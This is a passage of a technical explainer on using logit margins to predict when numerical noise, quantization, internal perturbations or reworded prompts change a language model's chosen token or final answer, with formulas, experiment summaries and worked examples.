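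An experiment with 8-bit numbers shows why the threshold has to match the noise. When only the final multiplication used an 8-bit format, the old threshold of 0.001 triggered recomputation at only 3 of about 25,600 positions and didn't help. Raising it to 0.25 triggered recomputation at about 4% of positions and made all 100 TinyLlama texts match. But when all of the model's linear layers used 8-bit numbers, only 10% of texts matched before recomputation, and recomputing the output added one percentage point because the vector reaching the final multiplication was already too different.

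### Calculating a flip rate from the margins

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* estimates how often flips should occur when the same model runs on two different GPUs. Let g be the margin at a position and Δ the change in that margin between the GPUs. A flip requires |Δ| to exceed g, and the change must also be in the direction that narrows the gap, which should happen about half the time. Treating margins and changes as independent, the probability of a flip at one position is

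$$p = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big],$$

and the probability that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

For small values of x, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. The flip probability p is then about ρ/2 times the average size of the change. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and every change has the median size found in bfloat16, about 0.063. Then p ≈ 0.003, so a 200-token answer would diverge about 47% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 96% of the time. With 32-bit computation, the median change between two of the GPUs was 0.000018, so a 1,000-token answer would diverge about 0.09% of the time.

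The number of flips is roughly proportional to the noise, so noise that is ten times smaller causes about ten times fewer flips, but only identical arithmetic removes them all. The researchers came close to eliminating flips by fixing the order of the additions in the linear layers. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the GPUs then disagreed on only one problem, where two tokens had tied exactly on one GPU.

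The formula was fairly accurate. In the 18 cases with any divergence, the share of diverging problems ranged from 0.08% to 100%, and the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. This test is easier than it seems, because in most of the bfloat16 cases the GPUs disagreed on more than two-thirds of the problems, so any high prediction would look roughly right. The cases with 32-bit computation are more informative, but few problems diverged in them.

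The assumption of independence may account for some of the overprediction. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested what predicts the size of the change caused by batching. Only the number format altered its typical size by more than about 40%. The changes were also slightly smaller where the model was uncertain. If the same is true between GPUs, the positions most likely to flip receive less noise than the formula assumes.

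Their results also show that most positions with small margins do not flip. In float16, changing the batch size from 1 to 32 flipped the token choice at 62 of 32,640 positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. All 62 had margins below 0.05, but only 4.4% of the positions with margins that small flipped.

### Training a model to have wider margins

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then tried to reduce flips by changing the model itself. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty of

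$$\max(0,\; a - m)$$

to the usual training loss, where m is the margin of the model's own top token and a is a target. Positions with a margin above the target incur no penalty. An earlier version penalised the margin of the correct token instead, which backfired. When the correct token was not already in first place, training pushed it up towards the leader and created new near-ties, and the median gap between the top two tokens fell from 1.125 to 0.625.

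They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on maths problems with and without the penalty, then compared greedy decoding alone and in a batch of 32.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a target margin of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differed between batch sizes | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Flips | 197 | 128 |
| Accuracy | 35.94% | 33.06% |
| Median margin at the flips | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Largest margin at a flip | 0.5 | 0.625 |

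The penalty prevented about a third of the flips but lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points. The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before because training doesn't change how the GPU rounds. Their median margin, 0.125, is one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and it was also the median at the first differing tokens in the bfloat16 comparison between GPUs. A system that recomputes low-margin positions would therefore still need about the same threshold. The reduction in flips didn't extend to programming problems.

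Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set the training target by doubling the 99.9th percentile of the measured change in the margin, using the same worst-case reasoning as the guarantee that no flip occurs if m > 2D. But D limits how far each logit can move, whereas they measured the change in the margin between logits, so doubling it seems to count the noise twice. The doubled value may still be a good target, since four of the six models in one comparison had the best trade-off there.

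### A Gaussian model of quantization

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, use a simple formula to predict flips caused by quantization. They studied reward models, which assign a single score to each response. Their margin is the difference between the scores of two responses rather than the logits of two tokens, but the derivation is the same.

Suppose the original margin is m > 0 and quantization changes it to m + ε, where ε is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The choice flips if ε is below −m. Dividing both sides by σ gives

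$$P(\text{flip}) = P\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} < -\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Margin divided by σ | Predicted chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

A chosen token has more than one competitor, so the formula gives a range for the chance of a flip. That chance is at least the largest chance that any single competitor overtakes the chosen token, and at most the sum of these chances over all competitors. In the Paris example, the gaps are 2.5, 4.0 and 5.0. If σ were 2 for each gap, the separate chances would be 10.6%, 2.3% and 0.6%, so the chance of a flip would be between 10.6% and 13.5%.

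Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on 2,985 pairs of responses, using models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and several ways of quantizing weights to 4 bits. They estimated σ from half the pairs and predicted the flip rate in the other half. The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations of model and method, typically by 20% to 45%. Between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. Smaller models had a larger share of their decisions in this range (25% for the smallest model and 7% for the largest under one method), which helps explain why quantization flipped more of their decisions.

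As with the number formats, flips could leave accuracy almost unchanged. In one model with a billion parameters, quantization changed 119 decisions, or 4%. Of these, 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

For a fixed σ, the flip probability predicted by the Gaussian formula always falls as the margin grows, so ranking decisions from most to least risky gives the same order as ranking them from smallest margin to largest. The formula is useful only for estimating how many flips to expect, and Shewale and colleagues found that measuring the flip rate on similar data worked better even for that.

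### Where the model breaks down

The formula did worse when Shewale and colleagues tested it on ordinary language models that compare two responses and answer "A" or "B", which is the task closest to choosing a token. Here the margin is the difference between the logits of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the responses. The formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases. In the worse of these, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the measured rate was 37.6%, partly because flips occurred at margins of three to five times σ, where the formula predicts almost none.

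They don't explain the overprediction for reward models. One possible cause of both errors is that the noise varies between inputs. Suppose σ is 0.5 for 90% of inputs and 3 for the rest, which makes the overall standard deviation about 1.06. At a margin of 1, the formula predicts a flip rate of 17%, but the actual rate is 5.7% because most inputs have little noise. At a margin of 4, it predicts 0.008%, but the actual rate is 0.9% because of the few very noisy inputs. A single σ can therefore predict too many flips at small margins and too few at large ones, and the predicted total may be too high or too low.

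The noise can also be too large for the margin to be informative. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used four software tools to convert four image classifiers and a text classifier to 8-bit numbers. Rane defined the margin as the gap between the top two probabilities and measured how well it predicted flips using the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped input has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.0.

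| Image classifier | Change in accuracy, percentage points | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.15 to −1.86 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| DeiT tiny | −0.06 to −0.80 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| MobileNetV3 | −2.57 to −55.35 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −9.33 to −84.25 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

Before the experiment, Rane predicted an AUROC of at least 0.85 for every standard 8-bit conversion of the image classifiers. This held only for the two models whose accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, many conversions changed so many decisions that even inputs with large margins flipped. One conversion of EfficientNet changed 98% of decisions. With only one competitor, noise that is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap can flip at most half of the decisions, so a rate this high must involve many competitors, noise that mostly narrows the gap, or both. Checking accuracy first would have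 identified these conversions as broken.

The noise scale σ can also differ between two versions made with the same method, so an estimate from one may not apply to the other. The 8-bit methods for the image classifiers use a small sample of inputs to choose how to round. Using one tool, Rane made two versions of ResNet-50 from different samples of 256 images. They disagreed with each other on 3.44% of images, almost as often as the first version disagreed with the original model (4.07%).

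### Setting a threshold from held-out data

The experiments above suggest the following procedure for identifying which token choices a quantized model might change, using only the original model's margins.

1. Collect prompts similar to those the model will receive, and split them into a calibration set and a test set. Split them by prompt, because positions in the same text are not independent.
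2. Run the original model twice under identical conditions to check that the results match. If they don't, the difference between the runs is a second source of noise.
3. Run both models on the same text, supplying the earlier tokens so that a flip does not change the context of later positions.
4. At each position in the calibration set, record the original margin, the change in the gap between the original top two tokens, and whether the top token changed.
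5. Estimate σ as the standard deviation of these changes. Report their mean as well, because the Gaussian formula assumes that it is zero.
6. Choose the smallest threshold for which flips at margins above it are acceptably rare in the calibration set.
7. On the test set, report how many positions fall below the threshold, how many flips occur there, and how many occur above it.

Choosing the threshold from observed flips is safer than using a multiple of σ, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise and it counts flips to any token. This matters especially for rounding, because about half of the bfloat16 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured were exactly zero and the rest came in steps, unlike a normal distribution. But flips can be rare. If none occur at n independent positions above the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence,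 so 3,000 positions without a flip would only rule out rates above roughly 0.1%.

That may not be strict enough for long texts. If one position in a thousand flipped above the threshold, and flips were independent, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such flip. A researcher who needs whole answers to match should set the threshold using the share of answers that diverge.

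Checking whether a new version of a model changes any decisions takes less work. Rane took the 200 inputs with the smallest margins from a separate pool of 2,000 and compared each converted model's decisions with the original's on only those inputs. This detected all 40 versions of the image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the full test, with no false alarms among the exact conversions. One version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of these 200 decisions, compared with 10 of 200 for randomly chosen inputs. The flip rate in such a sample is much higher than the overall rate, so estimating the overall rate still requires a random sample.

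## Predicting changes from internal noise and reworded prompts

Rounding errors are small and have little to do with a text's content, so a single noise scale can describe them fairly well for many prompts. Researchers who deliberately disturb a model's internal vectors can choose the size and direction of the disturbance. Rewording a prompt also changes these vectors, but the size and direction of the change depend on the prompt, so the clean margin alone predicts less reliably whether the token choice will change.

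### Displacements inside the model

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested margins on a simulated committee. Five agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding, debated three designs for a national health system over 20 rounds, and each agent read the transcript so far before adding to it. From the first ten tokens of each of five selected messages, the researchers took two tokens with low margins, one with a median margin and one with a high margin.

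At each of these positions, they added a vector once to the residual stream after layer 27, late in the network:

$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,\|h\|\,v ,$$

where v is a vector of length 1 and ε ranges from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, the added vector is as long as the residual stream itself. The model then carried on writing, and the researchers counted a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the original text. With ε = 0, the text came out identical in all 1,280 runs, so the procedure did not cause branches by itself.

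Low-margin positions branched in 604 of 5,120 runs (11.8%) and high-margin positions in none of 2,560. These totals combine displacements of very different sizes, but subtracting the researchers' reported subtotals separates them.

| Size of the displacement, ε | Branches at low-margin positions | Branches at high-margin positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
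| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20.0%) | 0 of 320 |
| 1.0 | 334 of 640 (52.2%) | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches came from the largest displacement, so the overall 11.8% rate depends mainly on which sizes the researchers tried. They describe the larger sizes as stress tests and do not claim that real disturbances are similar.

The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 2,560 high-margin runs cover only five positions and the 5,120 low-margin runs cover ten, with 512 runs per position. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai calculated the 95% interval for the low-margin rate, 10.9% to 12.7%, as if the runs were independent, and they offer it only as a description of this experiment.

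The contrast held in five other policy debates, where low-margin positions branched in 542 of 3,640 runs and high-margin ones in 3 of 1,820. High-margin tokens near the start of a message might mostly be punctuation or formatting, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only content-carrying tokens with letters or numbers. Low-margin positions then branched in 136 of 1,260 runs and high-margin ones in 0 of 1,260.

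A separate experiment tested the effect of direction by computing the gradient of the gap between the top two tokens and moving the residual stream along it both ways. Moving in the direction that narrows the margin caused a branch in 43.3% of 360 runs, compared with 2.5% for equally long moves in the direction that widens it. A first-order estimate already predicts which direction should cause more branches, but the experiment shows that the difference persists for large moves and through the rest of the computation. Some branches are expected even in the widening direction because the gradient involves only two tokens, and a third can overtake them both.

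In the main experiment, the displacements that caused branches had a median cosine of 0.0138 with the margin-narrowing direction, an angle of about 89°. Almost none of their length therefore contributed to narrowing the gap between the top two tokens, which helps explain why most branches needed such long displacements.

### Reworded questions

A reworded prompt changes the internal vectors at many positions and in every layer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* examines how well the clean margin predicts whether rewording will make a correct answer wrong. It uses 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and six published rewrites of each question. One kind of rewrite inserts irrelevant information, and another uses the form "It was X that...". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly and got 193 (8.1%) of the 2,394 rewrites of those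 questions wrong.

The margin here is the correct option's lead over the strongest other option. The AUROC is now the chance that a randomly chosen failed rewrite has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A smaller clean margin gives a higher risk score.

| Risk score for Qwen3-32B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate from the middle layer | 0.683 |
| Clean margin | 0.869 |
| Clean margin, displacement at the middle layer, and its growth by the final layers | 0.907 |
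| Clean margin, displacement at layer 52, and its growth by layer 54 | 0.953 |

The linear estimate uses the same first-order reasoning as attribution patching. Let δ be the change that the rewrite makes to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, halfway through the network. Let m_j be the correct option's clean lead over option j and g_j the gradient of that lead. The estimate is

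$$R = \max_j \frac{-g_j\cdot\delta}{m_j} .$$

This estimates the drop in the lead over each competing option as a fraction of that lead, so a value above 1 should mean the answer flips. Almost no rewrite had a value above 1, even though 193 answers flipped. The estimate also ranked rewrites less accurately than the clean margin alone.

A later experiment suggests that looking at a single position was part of the problem. It used 601 pairs of original and reworded questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. Rewording moved the correct answer's lead over its strongest clean competitor by an average of 1.15 logits in either direction. The researchers then patched only the last position's vector at layer 54 of 64 from the reworded run into the original run. A gradient-based estimate of the patch's effect was off by an average of 0.18 logits, but the patch's effect itself differed from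 that of the full rewording by an average of 0.39 logits. Even a perfect estimate of the patch's effect would therefore have missed the effect of changes elsewhere.

The other two scores measure the disturbance caused by rewording the prompt. Displacement is the distance between the original and reworded runs' vectors at one layer, and growth is the distance at a later layer divided by the distance at the earlier one. The researchers used logistic regression to combine these scores with the margin, and tested the fitted model on questions and kinds of rewrite left out of the fitting. For Gemma 4 31B, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.787 to 0.910.

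The researchers chose the best layers by scanning the same data, so 0.953 is probably somewhat too high. When they applied the MMLU score for Qwen3-32B to ReClor without refitting it, its AUROC was 0.926, below the clean margin's 0.956. A version that used the two distances instead of their ratio reached 0.978, but they devised it after seeing the first result, and only 15 of the 604 rewrites failed.

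AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases, so a score can rank them well and still give the wrong failure rate. In the same test, the original score predicted that 10.0% of the ReClor rewrites would fail, but only 2.5% did.

Displacement and growth also have limited practical use as predictors, because measuring them means running the reworded prompt through most of the network. Finishing the run takes little extra computation and shows whether the token choice changes. Of the scores in the table, only the clean margin is available before anyone rewords the prompt.

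Some of the failures may not be real, because the rewrites may have changed the task. In a later check of 600 question pairs, an AI screen rejected every example from three of the six kinds of rewrite for this reason. The researchers treat these judgements as preliminary. The combined score ranked the remaining rewrites almost as well as before, but only 19 of them had failed.

### Why a rewrite can overcome a large margin

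For 92 of the MMLU questions, some rewrites broke Qwen3-32B's answer and others did not. The clean margin can't distinguish between them because it is the same for every rewrite of a question. When the researchers paired a rewrite that broke the answer with one of the same question that didn't, the one that broke it had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger growth in 78%. Adding the two measures identified the rewrite that broke the answer in 81% of pairs.

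Whether a disturbance changes the answer depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose that the margin is 5.0 and that moving the final vector one unit directly towards the competitor's boundary reduces it by 1.0. One rewording of the prompt moves the vector 20 units, but only a tenth of that movement is towards the boundary, so the margin falls by 2.0 and the answer stays the same. Another rewording moves the vector only 8 units, but three-quarters of that movement is towards the boundary, so the margin falls by 6.0 and the answer changes.

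Many reworded prompts increase the correct answer's logit margin. In one set of ReClor rewrites that Qwen3-32B still answered correctly, the margin rose in 160 cases and fell in 154.

The researchers tested the effect of direction by swapping it between rewrites of the same question. They split the displacement at layer 54 into a part along the layer-52 displacement and a part perpendicular to it. For a failed rewrite, they replaced the perpendicular part's direction with the one from a successful rewrite. They kept the length of each part unchanged, so the displacement's size and growth stayed the same.

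The swap restored the correct answer in 33 of 44 failed rewrites (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions that turned the vector by the same angle. The reverse swap, which gave a successful rewrite the direction from a failed one, broke the answer in 34% of cases, compared with about 1% for random directions. These 44 questions are a selected group, since each had to have both a failed and a successful rewrite and allow a precise enough edit. Even so, the result shows that two disturbances with the same size and growth can have opposite effects on the answer.

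The harmful direction also depends on details unrelated to the rewording, such as the order of the answer options. The researchers presented ReClor questions with the options in four orders, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in every order before rewording. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in exactly one and none failed in all four. Calling a rewrite harmful without specifying the full prompt would therefore be misleading.

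The Gaussian formula used for quantization is less suited to reworded prompts because it assumes that the disturbance has a mean of zero and the same typical size for every input. For example, a rewrite that inserts a misleading remark might favour the same wrong option on every question. To estimate how often a kind of rewording will flip answers, a researcher should measure the changes in the margin on prompts reworded in that way, including the average change, rather than reuse a noise scale from rounding.

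### What repeated perturbation adds

A single margin doesn't account for the disturbance, but one can disturb the input several times and count how often the answer changes. Kalita and Singh tested whether this adds useful information, but they used image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to language. They altered each picture in six mild ways, such as rotating it by 2° or adding a little noise. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the top probability changed. They used this score to predict which of the original classifications were wrong.

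| Score | AUROC for detecting wrong classifications |
|---|---|
| Top probability on the original image | 0.876 |
| Logit margin on the original image | 0.874 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 |
| Share of labels that stayed the same | 0.700 |

The consistency score did worse than the margin and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain that a prediction is guaranteed not to flip unless its margin is small relative to the change in the logits. The margin is already known, so repeated perturbation can only add information through the size of that change. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515, barely better than guessing. The logits changed by about the same amount for correctly and incorrectly classified images, and the margin largely determined which predictions flipped.

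This doesn't contradict the results for reworded questions. Kalita and Singh looked for answers that were wrong from the start, whereas the other study was about which disturbance would make a correct answer wrong. Repeated runs may be more useful for the second task, because the clean margin is the same for every rewrite of a question.

Repeated perturbation also helped when noise or an attack had made the classifier overconfident. On noisy images, the consistency score's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. The score also helped to detect images that an attacker had subtly altered to cause a confident mistake. At the smallest attack strength, its AUROC for distinguishing these images from normal ones was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. In a separate test with a stronger attack, attackers who knew about the score could lower its AUROC to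 0.09, but then only 6% of their attacks changed the label, compared with 98% when they ignored the score.

Kalita and Singh's calibrated threshold gives a more direct test of predicting flips from a margin. With the permitted error set at 5%, no more than 0.3% of images exceeded the threshold and still flipped in any of 84 runs. But on average only 23% of images exceeded the threshold, with a range of 1.2% to 63.5% depending on the dataset and network type. A threshold can therefore be very reliable for a known disturbance but leave most decisions unclassified.

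### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* proposes another measure of stability, the Token Constraint Bound, which needs only a single run. It estimates how far the final normalised vector h can move before the model's next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen amount. To compute it, one first averages all the unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

$$\mu = \sum_v p_v w_v .$$

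The bound is then

$$B = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_v p_v^2\,\|w_v-\mu\|^2}} ,$$

where τ is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities, measured as a Euclidean distance. The denominator measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small movements of h, so the bound is a first-order estimate. It is large when the likely tokens have similar unembedding vectors, or when nearly all the probability belongs to one token.

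This differs from the distance to a flip. For example, suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, their unembedding vectors are 1 unit apart, and τ is 0.1.

| Logit margin | Probability of the top token | Distance to a flip | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 92.4% | 2.5 | 1.01 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The bound doesn't guarantee that the top token will stay the same. At a tie, the slightest movement can change the top token, but the bound is still 0.28 because such a movement hardly changes the probabilities. At a margin of 5.0, the bound is more than twice the distance needed to change the top token. Small movements there barely change the probabilities, but the probabilities change much faster nearer the boundary, and a first-order estimate doesn't account for this.

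The experiments, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, set τ to 1. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so a τ of 1 allows an almost complete change. The values are useful only for comparing one prompt with another, which is how the researchers use them.

The bound and the margin can move in opposite directions. Over 309 varied prompts, the correlation between them was −0.40. Squaring the probabilities makes the bound's denominator small when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so the bound can be large when the margin is tiny. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the correlation was +0.62.

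Unlike the margin, the bound accounts for how far apart the unembedding vectors are. The researchers confirmed this by moving the vectors of ten competing tokens closer to the top token's vector or further away, without changing the probabilities. The bound rose and fell as expected for 90% of prompts, but this test mostly checks the formula, which includes those distances. The distance to the nearest boundary includes the same information and relates more directly to a change of top token.

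Neither a large bound nor a large margin indicates that an answer is correct. On one school maths problem, the model answered correctly with a bound of 8.2 and a margin of 3.25. After the researchers added an irrelevant remark that the worker in the problem works seven days a week, the model answered incorrectly, with a bound of 47.0 and a margin of 5.23. Another prompt also led to a wrong answer, with a bound of about 49,450 and a margin of 11.29.

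The most practical evidence comes from choosing prompts. Prompts refined for both accuracy and a larger bound had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the right answer more probable. Ordinary accuracy was similar, at 72% and 70% respectively. But in a related comparison, which the paper describes as illustrative, the margin also rose from 1.5 to 4.0 on ambiguous MMLU questions as the bound increased, so the gains in stability don't show that the bound adds any information beyond the margin.

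### From a changed token to a changed answer

In a multiple-choice test, changing the top token changes the answer. In longer text, a disturbance can have three outcomes that a researcher should count separately:

- A changed token: a different token ranks first at one position, given the same preceding text.
- A changed continuation: the text that follows is also different.
- A changed answer: the result that someone takes from the text, such as a number, a decision or a working program, is different.

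The logit margin directly concerns only changes in the token choice, not changes in the later text or the answer. For example, the model may write "large" instead of "big" and leave the rest of the sentence the same. If it writes "The" instead of "Paris", the continuation has to change, but the answer may still be Paris.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of their low-margin branches to the end of the committee's debate. The later text differed in all 15 cases. An agent's stated preferences or the committee's decision also changed in four, including three in which the final decision was different. The researchers selected these cases because the text had already branched, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a disturbance would change a decision. Branches caused by random displacements could also affect the later debate. Once the text has changed, its effect depends on how the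 agents respond to it, no longer on the margin where it changed.

The tokens that flip most easily may also matter less. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* studies models that generate continuous vectors and then decode them into text. The researchers replaced the decoder with a simpler one that chose the same token about 97% of the time, then restored half of the tokens that differed in each text. Starting with the smallest-margin tokens gave a worse text score, as judged by a separate language model, than restoring the same number at random. Starting with rare words gave a better score. The differences were small (0.018 and 0.010 nats per token, where a nat is a unit of log-probability), but they show that the effect on the text can depend on which tokens change, not only on how many.

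Rare flips add up over a long text, as they did for one model running on two different GPUs. That calculation used a single average flip probability. If each position i has its own probability p_i instead, and flips are independent, the chance that the text changes somewhere is

$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) .$$

A few near-ties can account for almost all of this risk. Suppose 5% of positions are near-ties that each flip in 2% of runs, and every other position flips once in a million runs. A 1,000-token text then has a 63.6% chance of changing. Without its 50 near-ties, the chance would be about 0.1%.

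The estimated chance that the answer changes is the chance that the text changes times the share of changed texts that lead to a different result. Du and colleagues' comparison of two number formats gives a rough idea of this share for Qwen2.5-3B. About 3% of the changed programs had a different test result, and about 23% of the changed maths solutions switched between right and wrong. The maths figure excludes cases where one wrong answer replaced another. The table applies both shares to the example above.

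| Length in tokens | Near-ties | Chance that the text changes | Chance of a different result, at 3% of changed texts | Chance of a different result, at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 18.3% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63.6% | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 99.4% | 3.0% | 22.9% |

As the text gets longer, a change somewhere becomes almost certain, but the chance of a different result levels off at the assumed share. That share depends on the task. Two programs can use different variable names and still do the same thing, whereas a changed digit in the middle of a calculation can alter every later step. Margins can help locate where a text is likely to change, but measuring how often the answer changes requires letting the model finish both texts and comparing the results.
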